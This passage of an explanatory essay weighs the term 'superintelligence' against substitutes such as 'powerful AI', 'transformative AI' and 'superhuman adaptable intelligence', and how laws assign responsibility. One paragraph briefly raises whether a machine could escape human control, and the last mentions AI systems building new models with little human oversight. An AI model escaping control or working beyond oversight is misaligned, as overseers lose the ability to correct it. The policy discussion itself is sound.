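Critics of the word say it hides who is responsible. They argue that "super intelligence refused your loan" makes the machine sound like the one that decided, and leaves out the bank that bought it, the company that sold it and the manager who let it reject people without review. Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a related argument in 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with automated systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from this.

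The charge is fair against sentences like the one about the loan. It is less convincing as a general claim about the word, because a rule can use the word and still make somebody answerable. Hohl's statement for the SEC does both. *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reports that the statement puts final responsibility for financial statements on a company's management, who cannot pass it on to their technology suppliers. The Sanders–Casar bill also uses the word and puts its duties on companies.

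People who fear superintelligence make the opposite charge, that attacks on the word distract from a real danger. Whether a machine could escape human control depends on what it can do, so showing that "superintelligence" is a muddled term does not make any machine safer. But a senator who hears only that the idea is confused may conclude that there is nothing to regulate. Bream made part of this point on her programme when she said of the competing names that "the questions are still the same".

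This charge applies to anyone who infers from a bad word that there is no danger. It doesn't apply to Vallor, who thinks "superhuman" is the wrong description of AI and also wants much stricter governance of it. It also doesn't apply to someone who asks what exactly a bill would ban, since a ban on something undefined protects nobody. People who want to warn about superintelligence now have their own reason to argue about the word, because their warning will be harder to express if the public comes to use the term for every chatbot.

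### What the substitutes claim

Several writers have proposed other names, and these do not all refer to the same thing.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he uses in *Machines of Loving Grace* for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies at once, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. This is a claim about ability, much like Bostrom's. The term sounds more modest than "superintelligence", but its definition is hardly modest and keeps the comparison with human intelligence that critics of "super" dislike.

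Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 by its effects, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A machine that could outdo every scientist but stayed switched off would be powerful AI without being transformative. A hundred million clerical programs might be transformative if they replaced most office work, though none of them would be smarter than a clerk. The term therefore avoids the argument about whether intelligence is one quantity. Its drawback for lawmakers is that nobody can be sure a system is transformative until it has had such effects, which is late to start regulating it.

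In a 2025 *Science* paper, Gopnik and three colleagues called large AI models "cultural and social technologies". They compared them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that other people have produced. On this view, asking whether a language model is more intelligent than a person is like asking whether a library is. The term fits a chatbot that helps a student with an essay after learning from millions of other people's essays. It fits less well when developers give the chatbot tools and let it work alone for a week, because libraries don't take actions such as sending emails. The comparison also doesn't imply that the technology is safe, since markets and bureaucracies can do great harm.

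Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and three colleagues proposed the term "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in 2026. They mean a system that can *learn* to do better than people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They offered it as an alternative to "artificial general intelligence" because they doubt that even human intelligence is general and expect the best systems to specialise. A robot that cannot cook today might qualify if it could become better than any chef after a little practice. Because "superhuman" here describes what a system can become, a test would have to measure how quickly the system learns new skills. Applying the definition also requires a list of what is "important", as Bostrom's does.

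Laws can sometimes regulate AI without using terms like "superintelligent". Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on AI safety, to add audits and disclosure wherever AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. I. J. Good worried about the same process in 1965. An inspector could check how much of the work is still done by people without having to decide whether the machine is ultraintelligent.
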